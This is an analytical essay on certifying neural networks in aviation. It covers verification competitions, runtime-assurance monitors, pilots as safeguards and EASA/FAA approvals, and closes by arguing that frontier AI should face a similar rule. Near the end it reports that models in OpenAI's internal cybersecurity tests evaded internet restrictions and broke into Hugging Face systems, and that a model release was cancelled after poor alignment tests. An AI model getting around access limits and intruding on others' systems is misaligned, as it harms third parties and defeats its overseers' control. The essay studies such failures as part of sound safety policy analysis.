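Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition listed 13 tools. Its ACAS Xu problem set contains 186 network-property pairs, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not settle. Three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, showing that the property holds in 139 pairs and is false in 47, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These results therefore show that the tools work without showing that these prototype networks are safe.

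The most successful tools calculate limits on each layer's output from the range of possible inputs. Treating the units separately is fast but often gives limits that are too loose. In the two-unit example, the first unit lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so this method can show only that y is at most 3. The tools tighten such limits by tracking how units depend on the same input and, when necessary, splitting the problem into cases. They run much of this work on graphics processors.

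The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the properties specified for the largest concern only small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. A network is locally robust if such changes don't alter its answer, even if that answer is wrong.

Local robustness is also hard to prove for networks of moderate size. On a set of 200 problems with image classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, the best tool solved 160. The organisers had removed many easy cases, so the result understates what the tools can do on typical images. Training classifiers to be easy to verify can reduce their accuracy. In another set, one classifier trained this way was right on 83.5% of test images, and a tool could prove that it was both right and robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another, trained for changes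 of up to 8 steps, was right on only 57.2% and provably both right and robust on 35.5%.

Some problems are closer to what aviation needs. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks, with between 60,000 and 262,000 weights, that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. The properties to be checked include robustness, monotonicity (the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs change), and "if-then" rules that require an output range for a given input range. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, finding 45 properties true and 17 false. The results suggest that proofs are now practical for some useful networks that read sensors.

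Another set concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Nobody can write a formula for every picture of a taxiway, so researchers attached a second network that generates the picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variations. The combined network has only these four inputs, so researchers can state a property about images without defining them pixel by pixel. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the second network can generate, so it would leave out wet concrete at sunset if that network never learned to generate it.

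The tools make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. In general nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so the organisers catch a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. An authority would want stronger evidence before it accepted a tool's result in place of testing. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

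For language models, the obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proving a property over all texts up to a given length is infeasible, even for modest lengths, unless the permitted inputs have a structure that a verifier can exploit. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means they may fail to prove a true property, though they are designed never to accept a false one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained guarantees for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, but they cover only how parts of its first two layers weigh the words in the input, not what the model writes.

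### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a network without proving anything about it. They assume the network may do the worst thing physically possible at any moment, and they build a conventional system that can always recover. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard practice for this in 2017, called F3269. It first applied to drones, and ASTM later extended it to other aircraft.

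The design has four main parts. The learned controller flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor, written as conventional software, compares the aircraft's state with a safe limit. A switch takes control from the learned controller when the monitor's condition is met, and a simple backup then brings the aircraft to safety. The developer assures the monitor, switch and backup to the level the function requires.

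Suppose a learned controller flies a cargo drone low over hills, choosing its height to save energy. The drone must never go below a floor 50 metres above the ground. The backup levels the wings and pulls up. The monitor has to switch while there is still room for this, so it continually calculates the height the drone could lose:

d = e + vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

Here e is the largest altimeter error, v is the rate of descent, t is the delay before the backup takes effect, and a is the greatest downward acceleration the network could cause during that delay by pushing the nose down. The last term is the height lost while the backup stops the descent with an upward acceleration b.

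Let e be 10 metres, t half a second, and a and b both 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity. A drone descending at 20 metres per second could drop 10.6 metres during the delay and speed up to 22.5 metres per second. Stopping that descent takes another 4.5 seconds and 50.6 metres. Adding the altimeter error makes d about 71 metres, so the monitor must switch at 121 metres above the ground.

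| Rate of descent (m/s) | Margin above the floor (m) | Switching height above the ground (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 81 |
| 20 | 71 | 121 |
| 40 | 211 | 261 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size, training data or error rate, so the developers could switch to a network a thousand times larger and keep the same monitor, as long as the drone's physical limits stayed the same. This is the main attraction of runtime assurance, but it works only under three conditions.

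The monitor must be able to detect an unsafe state. It can check height easily, because an altimeter measures it directly. But if a power line across the valley is missing from the drone's map, the monitor won't detect the danger. The problem is worse for perception, where the unsafe state is often the network's own mistake. A monitor for a camera that looks for other aircraft would have to detect the aircraft itself, which is what the developers needed the network for. Dmitriev and colleagues used a second network to check their sign reader for a similar reason. A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the training data, but the network can still give a wrong answer for an image that does.

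The monitor must also detect the state in time. If the delay in the example were two seconds instead of half a second, the margin at 20 metres per second would grow from 71 to 150 metres, and the monitor would take over so early that the drone could hardly fly low. Designers always face this trade-off, because making a monitor more tolerant reduces interruptions to normal flying but increases the risk that it acts too late.

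Finally, a safe action must exist from every state in which the monitor might take over. Pulling up works over open country, but not in front of a slope steeper than the drone can climb, and it could bring the drone into the path of an aircraft above. The example also assumes that the drone is upright when the backup takes over. If the network can roll it upside down, the monitor also needs a limit on bank angle. A drone over a field can often land, while an airliner over an ocean has to keep flying for hours, so the airliner's backup has to do much more and is harder to keep simple.

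The monitor and the network also need sufficiently independent information. If both use the same altimeter and it sticks at 300 metres, the network may descend into the hill while the monitor still registers a safe height. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the network. If the same conditions cause the same mistake, returning control too soon could send the drone into repeated dives.

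When runtime assurance works, the network can improve efficiency or comfort while conventional software keeps the aircraft safe. But the better the monitor and backup are, the less the aircraft may need the network. If a conventional landing aid is accurate enough to check a camera's guidance all the way to the runway, the autopilot could follow the landing aid instead. Runtime assurance is most useful where it is easy to check that a state is safe but hard to choose the best action.

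### The pilot as safeguard

An advisory system leaves the action to a pilot, who can compare the advice with other information. This is a strong safeguard for a network that suggests cruising altitudes, because the pilot has minutes to think, the flight management computer gives an independent estimate of fuel, and a poor suggestion usually wastes money without endangering lives.

Relying on the pilot to catch a learned component's errors is a weaker safeguard when the errors are rare and must be noticed quickly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when their other instruments accurately showed otherwise.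 The participants were students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to airline crews, but the same research group found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator.

Accidents with conventional automation show the same problem. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed on approach to Amsterdam, killing nine people. A faulty altimeter had indicated that the plane was already at the runway, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle. The crew had independent information from a second, working altimeter and from instruments that showed the speed falling, but they reacted only when the stall warning sounded at about 460 feet, which was too late.

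A late takeover can also fail when the automation is right to hand over control. Later that year, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the surprised crew stalled it and did not recover in the roughly four minutes before it hit the sea. All 228 people aboard died. In runtime assurance terms, the monitor and the switch worked, but the backup, the crew, failed. A pilot can handle situations that no designer foresaw, but an engineer can't calculate a pilot's response with the half-second precision possible for a simple backup.

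As networks improve, pilots may find it harder to catch their mistakes. Suppose an advisory network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 approaches. A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year for 30 years flies 12,000, so about eight out of nine pilots would never see such an error. They would have good reason to trust the system and almost no practice in catching its mistakes. Simulator training can supply some of that practice, though pilots in a simulator expect things to go wrong.

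An imperfect aid can still be better than none. In an invented example, pilots looking out of the window spot 60% of conflicting aircraft and a detector finds 95%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of the aircraft are missed by both. If pilots look out less because they have the detector, and spot only 20% of the aircraft it misses, the figure rises to 4%. That is twice what a safety assessment based on independence would predict, but a tenth of the 40% that pilots miss without the detector. The detector is worth having, but its developers cannot count on pilots to catch its misses at their unaided rate.

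Sometimes pilots should not second-guess the system. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision avoidance system's instruction to climb. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. All 71 people aboard died. International rules now require pilots to follow the avoidance system when it conflicts with the controller. Designers of such a system cannot count on the pilot to filter out bad advice, because the two aircraft are safe only if both crews comply at once.

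### How far each design can lower the assurance level

A proof is evidence that a network meets some of the requirements of its assurance level. It does not change the level, because the network's failure would do as much harm as before. For a small network with a complete specification, such evidence might eventually support an application above level C, but EASA's present limit makes no exception for proved networks.

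An independent check by the pilot takes effect earlier, in the hazard assessment. If the crew can reliably notice an error and deal with it, the failure condition is less severe, and the network needs a lower assurance level. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (concept paper Issue 02) prohibits reducing levels inside a learned component, but this does not affect the pilot's check, because the assessment sets the lower level from the start. The assessment must still justify the claim that the crew can notice and handle errors, and the evidence on over-reliance makes that hard when they have only seconds to act.

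Runtime assurance depends more than the other designs on ARP4754's rule for how far the assurance levels of independent parts can be lowered. If the combined failure of the parts would be catastrophic, one part can be level A and the others as low as level C, provided their individual failures don't require a higher level. If the combined failure would be hazardous, one part can be level B and the others as low as level D. With a level A monitor and backup, a neural network could therefore be used at level C in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Level C is the highest level that EASA currently accepts for supervised learning.

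Whether EASA would allow this design depends on what counts as part of the learned component. If the monitor does, the network gets no reduction, and the level A monitor puts the whole component outside the limit. If the monitor and backup form a separate conventional subsystem, the design would comply under the narrow reading of the rule but not under the broad reading by Bezzecchi and colleagues.

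The narrow reading fits EASA's reasons better, since the missing methods concern what happens inside networks and the monitor does not rely on them. But it would give applicants a reason to draw the boundary wherever it lowers the level. The second CoDANN project returned to the division of levels between a network and the components around it because, according to Cima and colleagues, the subject deserved more consideration than the first project had given it. Drawing a boundary between two parts does not make them independent, so the applicant would still have to show that the monitor uses separate information, acts in time and has a safe action available, whichever component it belongs to.

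## What has been approved, and whether the approach has worked

As of early October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have certified a safety-related learned component for a civil aircraft, at any assurance level. A certificate could exist without an announcement, but the companies closest to one have publicised every step towards it, so their silence is fairly good evidence that none has been issued. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reported that civil aviation still had no certified safety-critical AI. When EASA described its AI work to the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and a proposed rule, but no certified product.

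### Approvals short of a certificate

Some companies hold approvals connected with machine learning that do not certify a product. For example, the FAA accepted a means of compliance for Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network. Collins sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results, and the FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper that applies to several technical standard orders. The agreement settles how Collins may show that the network complies at level D, but it does not approve a device that contains the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report no such approval.

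Merlin (2026), an American developer of autonomous flight systems, announced in August 2026 that it had concluded an issue paper on AI that processes natural language. It had also reached the third of the four audits an authority normally uses to monitor a software project. New Zealand's aviation authority had just certified Merlin as a design organisation, so the company's authorised engineers can approve certain design changes themselves. That certificate covers Merlin's staff and procedures, and the flight system itself has not yet been certified.

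In a January 2026 press release, Destinus, the defence company that bought Daedalean, called Daedalean's technologies "certified" (Destinus, 2026). The word appears in the standard company description at the end, and Destinus did not name a certificate. Daedalean was still working towards its first approval a few months earlier, so this is probably loose marketing.

Much of the recent activity involves AI that is less directly involved in controlling the aircraft. EASA chose ten of 50 AI systems as finalists for an award at its September 2026 conference. According to AVweb, the finalists include software that helps crews compare options, a tool that analyses safety reports, and another that helps engineers work through certification requirements.

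### PilotEye and Ailumina Vista

Most people expected the first certificate to go to a traffic detector from Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on learning assurance. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, began as a joint product with Avidyne, an American avionics maker. The helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. In both, a neural network searches camera images for anything the aircraft could hit, including gliders, birds and drones that do not transmit their position. The system shows the pilot what it has found, and the pilot decides what to do. Daedalean wants both versions certified at level C, the highest level EASA currently accepts.

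Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, with EASA validating the design in parallel, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. By April 2022 the FAA had written an issue paper and EASA a certification review item. Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*, a roadmap from that period, projected certification in 2023. Daedalean also planned a landing system for 2024 that would control the aircraft in an emergency. That system needed level B, which EASA had already said it expected to exclude.

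The expected date then moved back several times. In February 2024 Daedalean told the trade publication AIN (2024) that it was aiming for the end of that year or early 2025. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) also gave early 2025. That October, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework made a first Level 1 certification possible in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, 2024). By June 2025 the target was the end of the year, according to a promotional article in AIN, *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same target in August (Scerri, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, 2025). According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence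 concept paper*, Soudain has also mentioned early 2026, which has now passed too.

By June 2025, three and a half years after the application, the project had passed two of its four audits, and the third was due to start that summer. The first two audits normally cover planning and development. The third covers verification, when an applicant must produce evidence that the network generalises and stays robust. Nobody seems to have announced the result of the third audit.

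Ailumina Vista has flown for more than 1,200 hours, according to Sourcehere, a product directory. Even if it never failed in that time, the usual statistical rule would support only a claim of less than one failure in 400 hours, at 95% confidence. The target for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 hours. The detector's own failure rate does not have to meet that target if pilots can catch its mistakes, but most of the argument for its safety still has to come from tests on recorded images and the safety assessment rather than from flight hours.

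### Why the detector is late

Neither the companies nor the authorities have published an account of how much each cause contributed to the delay, but the order of events rules out some explanations.

Little of the time was spent waiting for a written rule. EASA's special condition for such projects, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, is dated 19 April 2022, only four months after the application. But EASA warned that it would update the concept paper behind the condition, and it published Issue 02 in March 2024, so Daedalean had to work with guidance that was still changing.

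The system's novelty seems to have slowed certification. Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, told Aerospace Testing International that the company still hoped for certification that year but that the novelty put the date at risk. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had tried the new assurance concepts in practice before this project, and that the two authorities were following each other's progress to stay aligned. Delegations from both spent several weeks at Daedalean's offices. A second applicant might be certified faster, because some of this work was on the assurance method.

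Engineering took time as well. In the same interview, Schwinn expected to have finished systems only by the middle of that year. Daedalean later brought in another company, AEE, to help engineer and produce the hardware. According to Daedalean, Gouverneur described this as a significant advance towards certification. In August 2025 Daedalean was still flying over deserts, mountains and other terrain in Europe and the United States to collect data. These flights are hard to classify as engineering or assurance, because a detector needs varied data to work at all and EASA also asks for evidence that the data are complete. Looser rules would have spared Daedalean only the flights it made to provide that evidence.

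In May 2025 AIN (2025) named Moog, another avionics maker, as Daedalean's only publicly acknowledged partner and described the work with Avidyne as dating from 2021, so the Avidyne partnership may have weakened. Daedalean has also changed owners. Destinus announced in August 2025 that it would buy the company, and completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs. It put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes and listed interceptors and cruise missiles among the uses for Daedalean's technology, while promising that the civil work would continue. The sale could easily explain why there has been no news of the project in 2026, though it came too late to explain why the project missed its 2023 and early 2025 target dates.

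Money may have been a factor throughout. Hughes (2023) reported that Daedalean expected about a hundred installations a year after certification, a small market from which to recover the cost of a new certification method.

EASA allowed supervised learning at level C the whole time, so its criticality limit did not hold the detector back. The limit did block the level B landing system.

### The runway-overrun system

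EASA did not originally expect to approve the traffic detector first. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approval might go to a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew when the aircraft is unlikely to stop before the end of the runway. Traffic detection might come second, with both approvals within 12 months.

Calculating the basic stopping distance does not need machine learning. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres to stop. If a wet runway reduces the deceleration to 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs 1,633 metres. Airbus has had a conventional system of this type since 2009. A neural network might help with the inputs, for example by estimating how slippery the runway is. That would be a sensible first project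 because engineers could check the network against the simple formula.

In July 2026 EASA approved an overrun alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliners, which Brazil's authority had already certified. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* explains that the system keeps recalculating the risk during the final approach, whereas crews traditionally work out landing performance once, before arrival. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) attributes the warnings to "predictive algorithms". That phrase could equally describe the formula above or a neural network, and neither article mentions machine learning. The Embraer approval should therefore not count as the AI certification that EASA was expecting. Nobody seems to have announced an EASA approval of a learned version.

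### What the accident record supports

No certified learned component has caused an accident, but none is in service, so the absence of accidents is not evidence that the limit works. People who praise aviation's approach usually mean the overall safety of airlines, which is very good. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million, with 244 deaths on board. In 2023 it counted one, with 72 deaths. In 2025, three crashes, at Ahmedabad, in Washington and in the Russian Far East, killed more than 350 people aboard airliners. Annual totals vary this much because one large crash can account for most of a year's deaths.

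If an average flight lasts about two hours, the 2024 figure is equivalent to one fatal accident per 12 million flight hours. The 1960s estimate behind the 10⁻⁹ target was one severe accident per million hours. That is roughly a tenfold improvement, although accidents are defined slightly differently in the two figures.

Airlines achieved this almost entirely without learned components, and software rules were only one of the reasons. Engines also became more reliable, cockpits gained terrain warnings, training improved, and investigators published what they learned from each crash. Software's record is still impressive, because investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to code that failed to carry out its requirements. When software has contributed to an accident, the requirements have usually been at fault. In 2008, for example, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus sent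 brief false readings to the flight control computers, whose software had not been designed to filter out that pattern. The aircraft pitched down twice, and more than a hundred people were injured.

The record is therefore good evidence for the assurance of conventional software, especially for the steps between requirements and code, which a neural network does not have. It supports the limits on learning only indirectly. It shows that authorities can demand evidence before a system enters service and still have a large, working industry, and it sets a standard that a careless approval could damage. It can't show that the line belongs between levels B and C, or that learning assurance would catch a bad network. Testing either claim would require networks that have passed the process and then flown for years.

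### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators allow a system to perform a role only if current methods can show that it is safe in that role. The worst recent failure of this approach involved conventional software that the FAA had approved.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed this angle was too large. In October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to raise it, and all 189 people aboard died. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

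MCAS worked as its requirements specified. Stricter testing of the code against those requirements would not have found the flaw, because the requirements themselves allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor and activate repeatedly. They passed review because of the hazard assessment, in which Boeing rated an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds and respond with a familiar procedure. It did not test how pilots would cope when the same false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree.

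The table shows how much depended on the rating for an assumed fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million hours a year in total.

| Rating of the failure condition | Target per flight hour | How often the fleet may experience it | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 12 times a year | Yes, if rare enough |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Once in about 8 years | Yes, if rare enough |
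| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Once in about 830 years | No |

A dozen of these events a year would mean a dozen unpleasant flights if pilots can handle them, but could mean a dozen crashes if they can't. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out the single sensor whatever its failure rate. The matching rule gave no protection here because it starts from the severity assigned to a failure. Boeing's methods were adequate for a function whose failure was major, but this failure was worse than major.

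A reviewer with nothing to gain from the lower rating might have caught this. The FAA, following its normal practice, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic, but the FAA did not hear about it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training.

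The authorities were also slow to correct the mistake. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the design would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on reminding pilots of the procedure. Authorities grounded the fleet only after the second crash. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts once per event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back. Congress also restricted what the FAA may delegate.

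EASA's limit on learned components depends on the same kind of assessment, and often on the same assumption about pilots. Suppose an applicant rates a network's errors as major because the crew will notice them, but in service the crew does not. The network would then be doing a job that the limit is supposed to prohibit, even though all the paperwork was in order. It could also be harder to fix than MCAS. Engineers could find and rewrite the faulty requirements for MCAS, but retraining a network to remove one error may create another.

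Regulators still delegate, as Merlin's new powers in New Zealand show. The company's technology chief, Tim Burns, argues that a regulator does not grant such powers without examining an organisation closely, and Merlin reports that the regulator assessed its engineers' qualifications, its procedures and its record-keeping. This is a reasonable defence of delegation for routine changes, but a weaker one for hazard ratings. A competent organisation can still misjudge its own product, as Boeing did despite being about as experienced as a manufacturer can be.

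### What caution costs

Certification also harms people if it keeps out a device that would have prevented accidents. A pilot can easily miss a glider that doesn't transmit its position. Power lines are another danger for low-flying aircraft, and according to AIN, around 30% of collisions with them are fatal. Existing warning systems rely on maps, which go out of date, or on electromagnetic signals, which unpowered wires don't emit. Daedalean is developing a neural network to detect the wires themselves.

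The delay in certifying the traffic detector has probably done little direct harm, but the harm would be large if the delay also held back wide adoption. Daedalean forecast a hundred installations a year. At that rate, certification in 2023 would have put an average of 150 detectors in service over the next three years, or 450 aircraft-years of use. If one aircraft in 10,000 had a mid-air collision each year (an invented rate) and the detector prevented every one (no real detector would), those three years of use would have prevented an expected 0.045 collisions, which is about a one in 22 chance of preventing a single collision. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay for a fleet of 100,000 aircraft would result in ten collisions that the detector would have prevented.

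Each year without a first approval also postpones some of the operational experience that EASA wants before it reconsiders levels A and B. If each of those aircraft had flown 100 hours a year, the three years would have produced 45,000 hours of service data, nearly 40 times the hours Ailumina Vista has flown in tests.

How much people lose because of the criticality limit itself depends on whether conventional software can do the same job. Daedalean's emergency landing system was outside the limit, but Garmin, an avionics company, had won approval for a conventional one in 2020. Garmin's system uses satellite navigation and stored airport data to land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses, so passengers in those aircraft have lost little by waiting for a neural network. The limit does keep out something useful where someone is jamming the satellite signals, because a camera system would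 be valuable there and conventional software can't easily replace it.

### Industry's complaint and the regulators' answer

Industry's main published complaint is about duplication. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that applicants may have to do the work twice if EASA and the FAA do not agree on a common process. They think the cost could make some systems uneconomic, including ones that would help rescue crews find casualties or warn helicopter pilots of unexpected obstacles. They want each authority to accept the other's findings, run joint pilot projects and publish more detailed interim guidance for common uses, but they do not ask EASA to open levels A and B. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* also calls collaboration between industry and government critical, and commits the association's members to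 maintaining the present safety record.

The FAA and EASA have jointly promised to make full use of the agreement under which each relies on the other's work, but they want different things from the planned industry standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the model they install. It wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the intended conditions. EASA is more concerned that the standard should arrive in time for its rulemaking and cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft. Evidence that satisfies one authority may not fully satisfy the other.

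EASA agrees that some AI applications reduce existing risks, but says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that the effort required should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. This is a good answer to the argument that a useful product should face a weaker standard. It does not address duplicated work, which adds cost without necessarily adding safety.

PilotEye's review suggests that closer cooperation would help less than industry hopes. The FAA has worked alongside EASA on the review from the beginning, which is much of what Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend. After nearly five years, PilotEye still has no announced certificate.

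## The argument for holding frontier AI to the same rule

Some safety researchers, and lately some AI companies, want frontier AI to follow a rule like aviation's, under which a system gets a role only if current methods can show that it is safe there. The full argument has five premises:

1. The evidence required for a system should rise with the harm its failure could cause.
2. Where nobody can yet produce that evidence, the system should not get the role, and the standard should stay where it is.
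3. Failures of frontier AI could be at least as harmful as an air crash.
4. Developers can produce usable evidence for some frontier systems or some roles.
5. Someone can enforce a refusal.

Therefore, frontier AI should have only the roles in which its developers can assure it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what ought to happen, and the rest are about facts. The rule amounts to a ban if premise 4 is false, and is only advice if premise 5 is false.

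A model's role includes both the job it does and what it can reach while doing it, so even a training run or an internal test can be a role. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

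### Evidence in proportion to harm

Premise 1 follows from ordinary reasoning about expected losses. Suppose that one use of a system brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it fails and causes a loss L. On average the use is worthwhile only if pL is less than B, so the highest tolerable failure probability is B/L. As with test hours for software, 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure, and putting B/L in place of p gives the number of trials:

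n ≈ 3L/B

If a failure does a thousand times as much harm as one use does good, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough. If the ratio is a million, the tester needs 3 million.

The benefit appears in this formula but not in premise 1, so the premise holds only when the benefits are similar. Aviation makes some allowance for differences in benefit. FAA guidance for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes sets the target for catastrophic failures at one per million flight hours, a thousand times looser than for airliners, partly because stricter rules were keeping useful safety equipment out of small cockpits.

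Letting AI developers weigh B against L themselves would be risky, because they collect much of the benefit while others may bear most of the loss. A company that expects to pay for a tenth of the damage would tolerate a failure probability ten times too high. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose correcting this with safety documentation and clearer liability, drawing on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

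Liability works as long as the company can pay for the damage. The blogger thezvi applies this test to OpenAI's training runs in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would accept some expected interference with outsiders if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and paid for it, but he considers unbounded damage a very different situation. Someone has to ask for the evidence before harms that large can occur.

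OpenAI already accepts a version of premise 1. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment. A system with Critical capability could open up new routes and also needs safeguards during development. However, OpenAI grades what the model can do, whereas an aviation authority grades the function that might fail.

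### Withholding the role

Premise 2 is more contentious. The main argument for it is that if the standard fell wherever evidence was hard to get, the systems engineers understand least would face the weakest checks, and developers would have little reason to pay for better methods.

The premise also depends on how long the wait will be. Suppose a role would bring a benefit of B a year, there is a chance q that the system is unsafe and would cause a loss L, and better methods would settle the question in T years. Going ahead now costs qL on average, while waiting costs BT. Waiting is therefore better if

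q > BT/L

If the methods are three years away and the loss equals a thousand years of benefit, waiting is better unless the chance that the system is unsafe is below 0.3%. If the loss equals only ten years of benefit, the threshold is 30%. If the methods never arrive, waiting gives up the whole benefit. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for severe harms and for evidence that is likely to arrive.

Opponents of waiting can also point out that some evidence comes only from use. In a post on models that work on one task for a long time, OpenAI describes how it paused an internal deployment after incidents and turned the observed failures into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely after deployment resumed. OpenAI calls the general approach of releasing systems step by step and learning from what goes wrong iterative deployment.

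Aviation's history seems to support this approach. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts an American airline passenger's risk of dying at less than 1 in 98 million, and attributes this to hard lessons over more than a century and constant analysis of operational data. The industry flew the first airliners without assuring them to 10⁻⁹ per hour, then investigated the crashes and tightened the rules.

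But the industry could learn from crashes because each one did limited damage and authorities could ground the other aircraft. Premise 2 also allows plenty of learning. It keeps a model out of a particular role, but a developer may still use the same model where mistakes are easy to reverse, much as EASA wants experience at level C before it reconsiders levels A and B. Iterative deployment conflicts with the premise only where the first serious failure might be impossible to undo.

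David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the company has reached that point. He left and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he considers it reactive to fix problems only when they emerge. According to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*, OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from outgrowing its engineers' ability to manage them, and that it pauses training or delays launches when necessary. OpenAI's stated position is therefore consistent with premise 2.

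OpenAI's recent conduct partly supports this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. The next month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in alignment tests.

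Its competitor Anthropic did the opposite in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures. The blogger thinks the change broke promises that many people had relied on, and that the new text is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" (thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He notes that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company.

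### How harmful a failure could be

The deadliest aviation accident, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Most airliner crashes kill far fewer. Premise 3 therefore requires only a credible AI failure that could kill a few hundred people, a much smaller toll than in the disasters that dominate public debate.

Premise 3 also doesn't specify how likely such a failure is. A hazard assessment likewise grades effects before likelihood. Much of the argument over AI is about likelihood. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British government's AI safety institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, which comments that such predictions are impossible to test. Someone who thinks Irving's figure is absurd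 can still accept premise 3.

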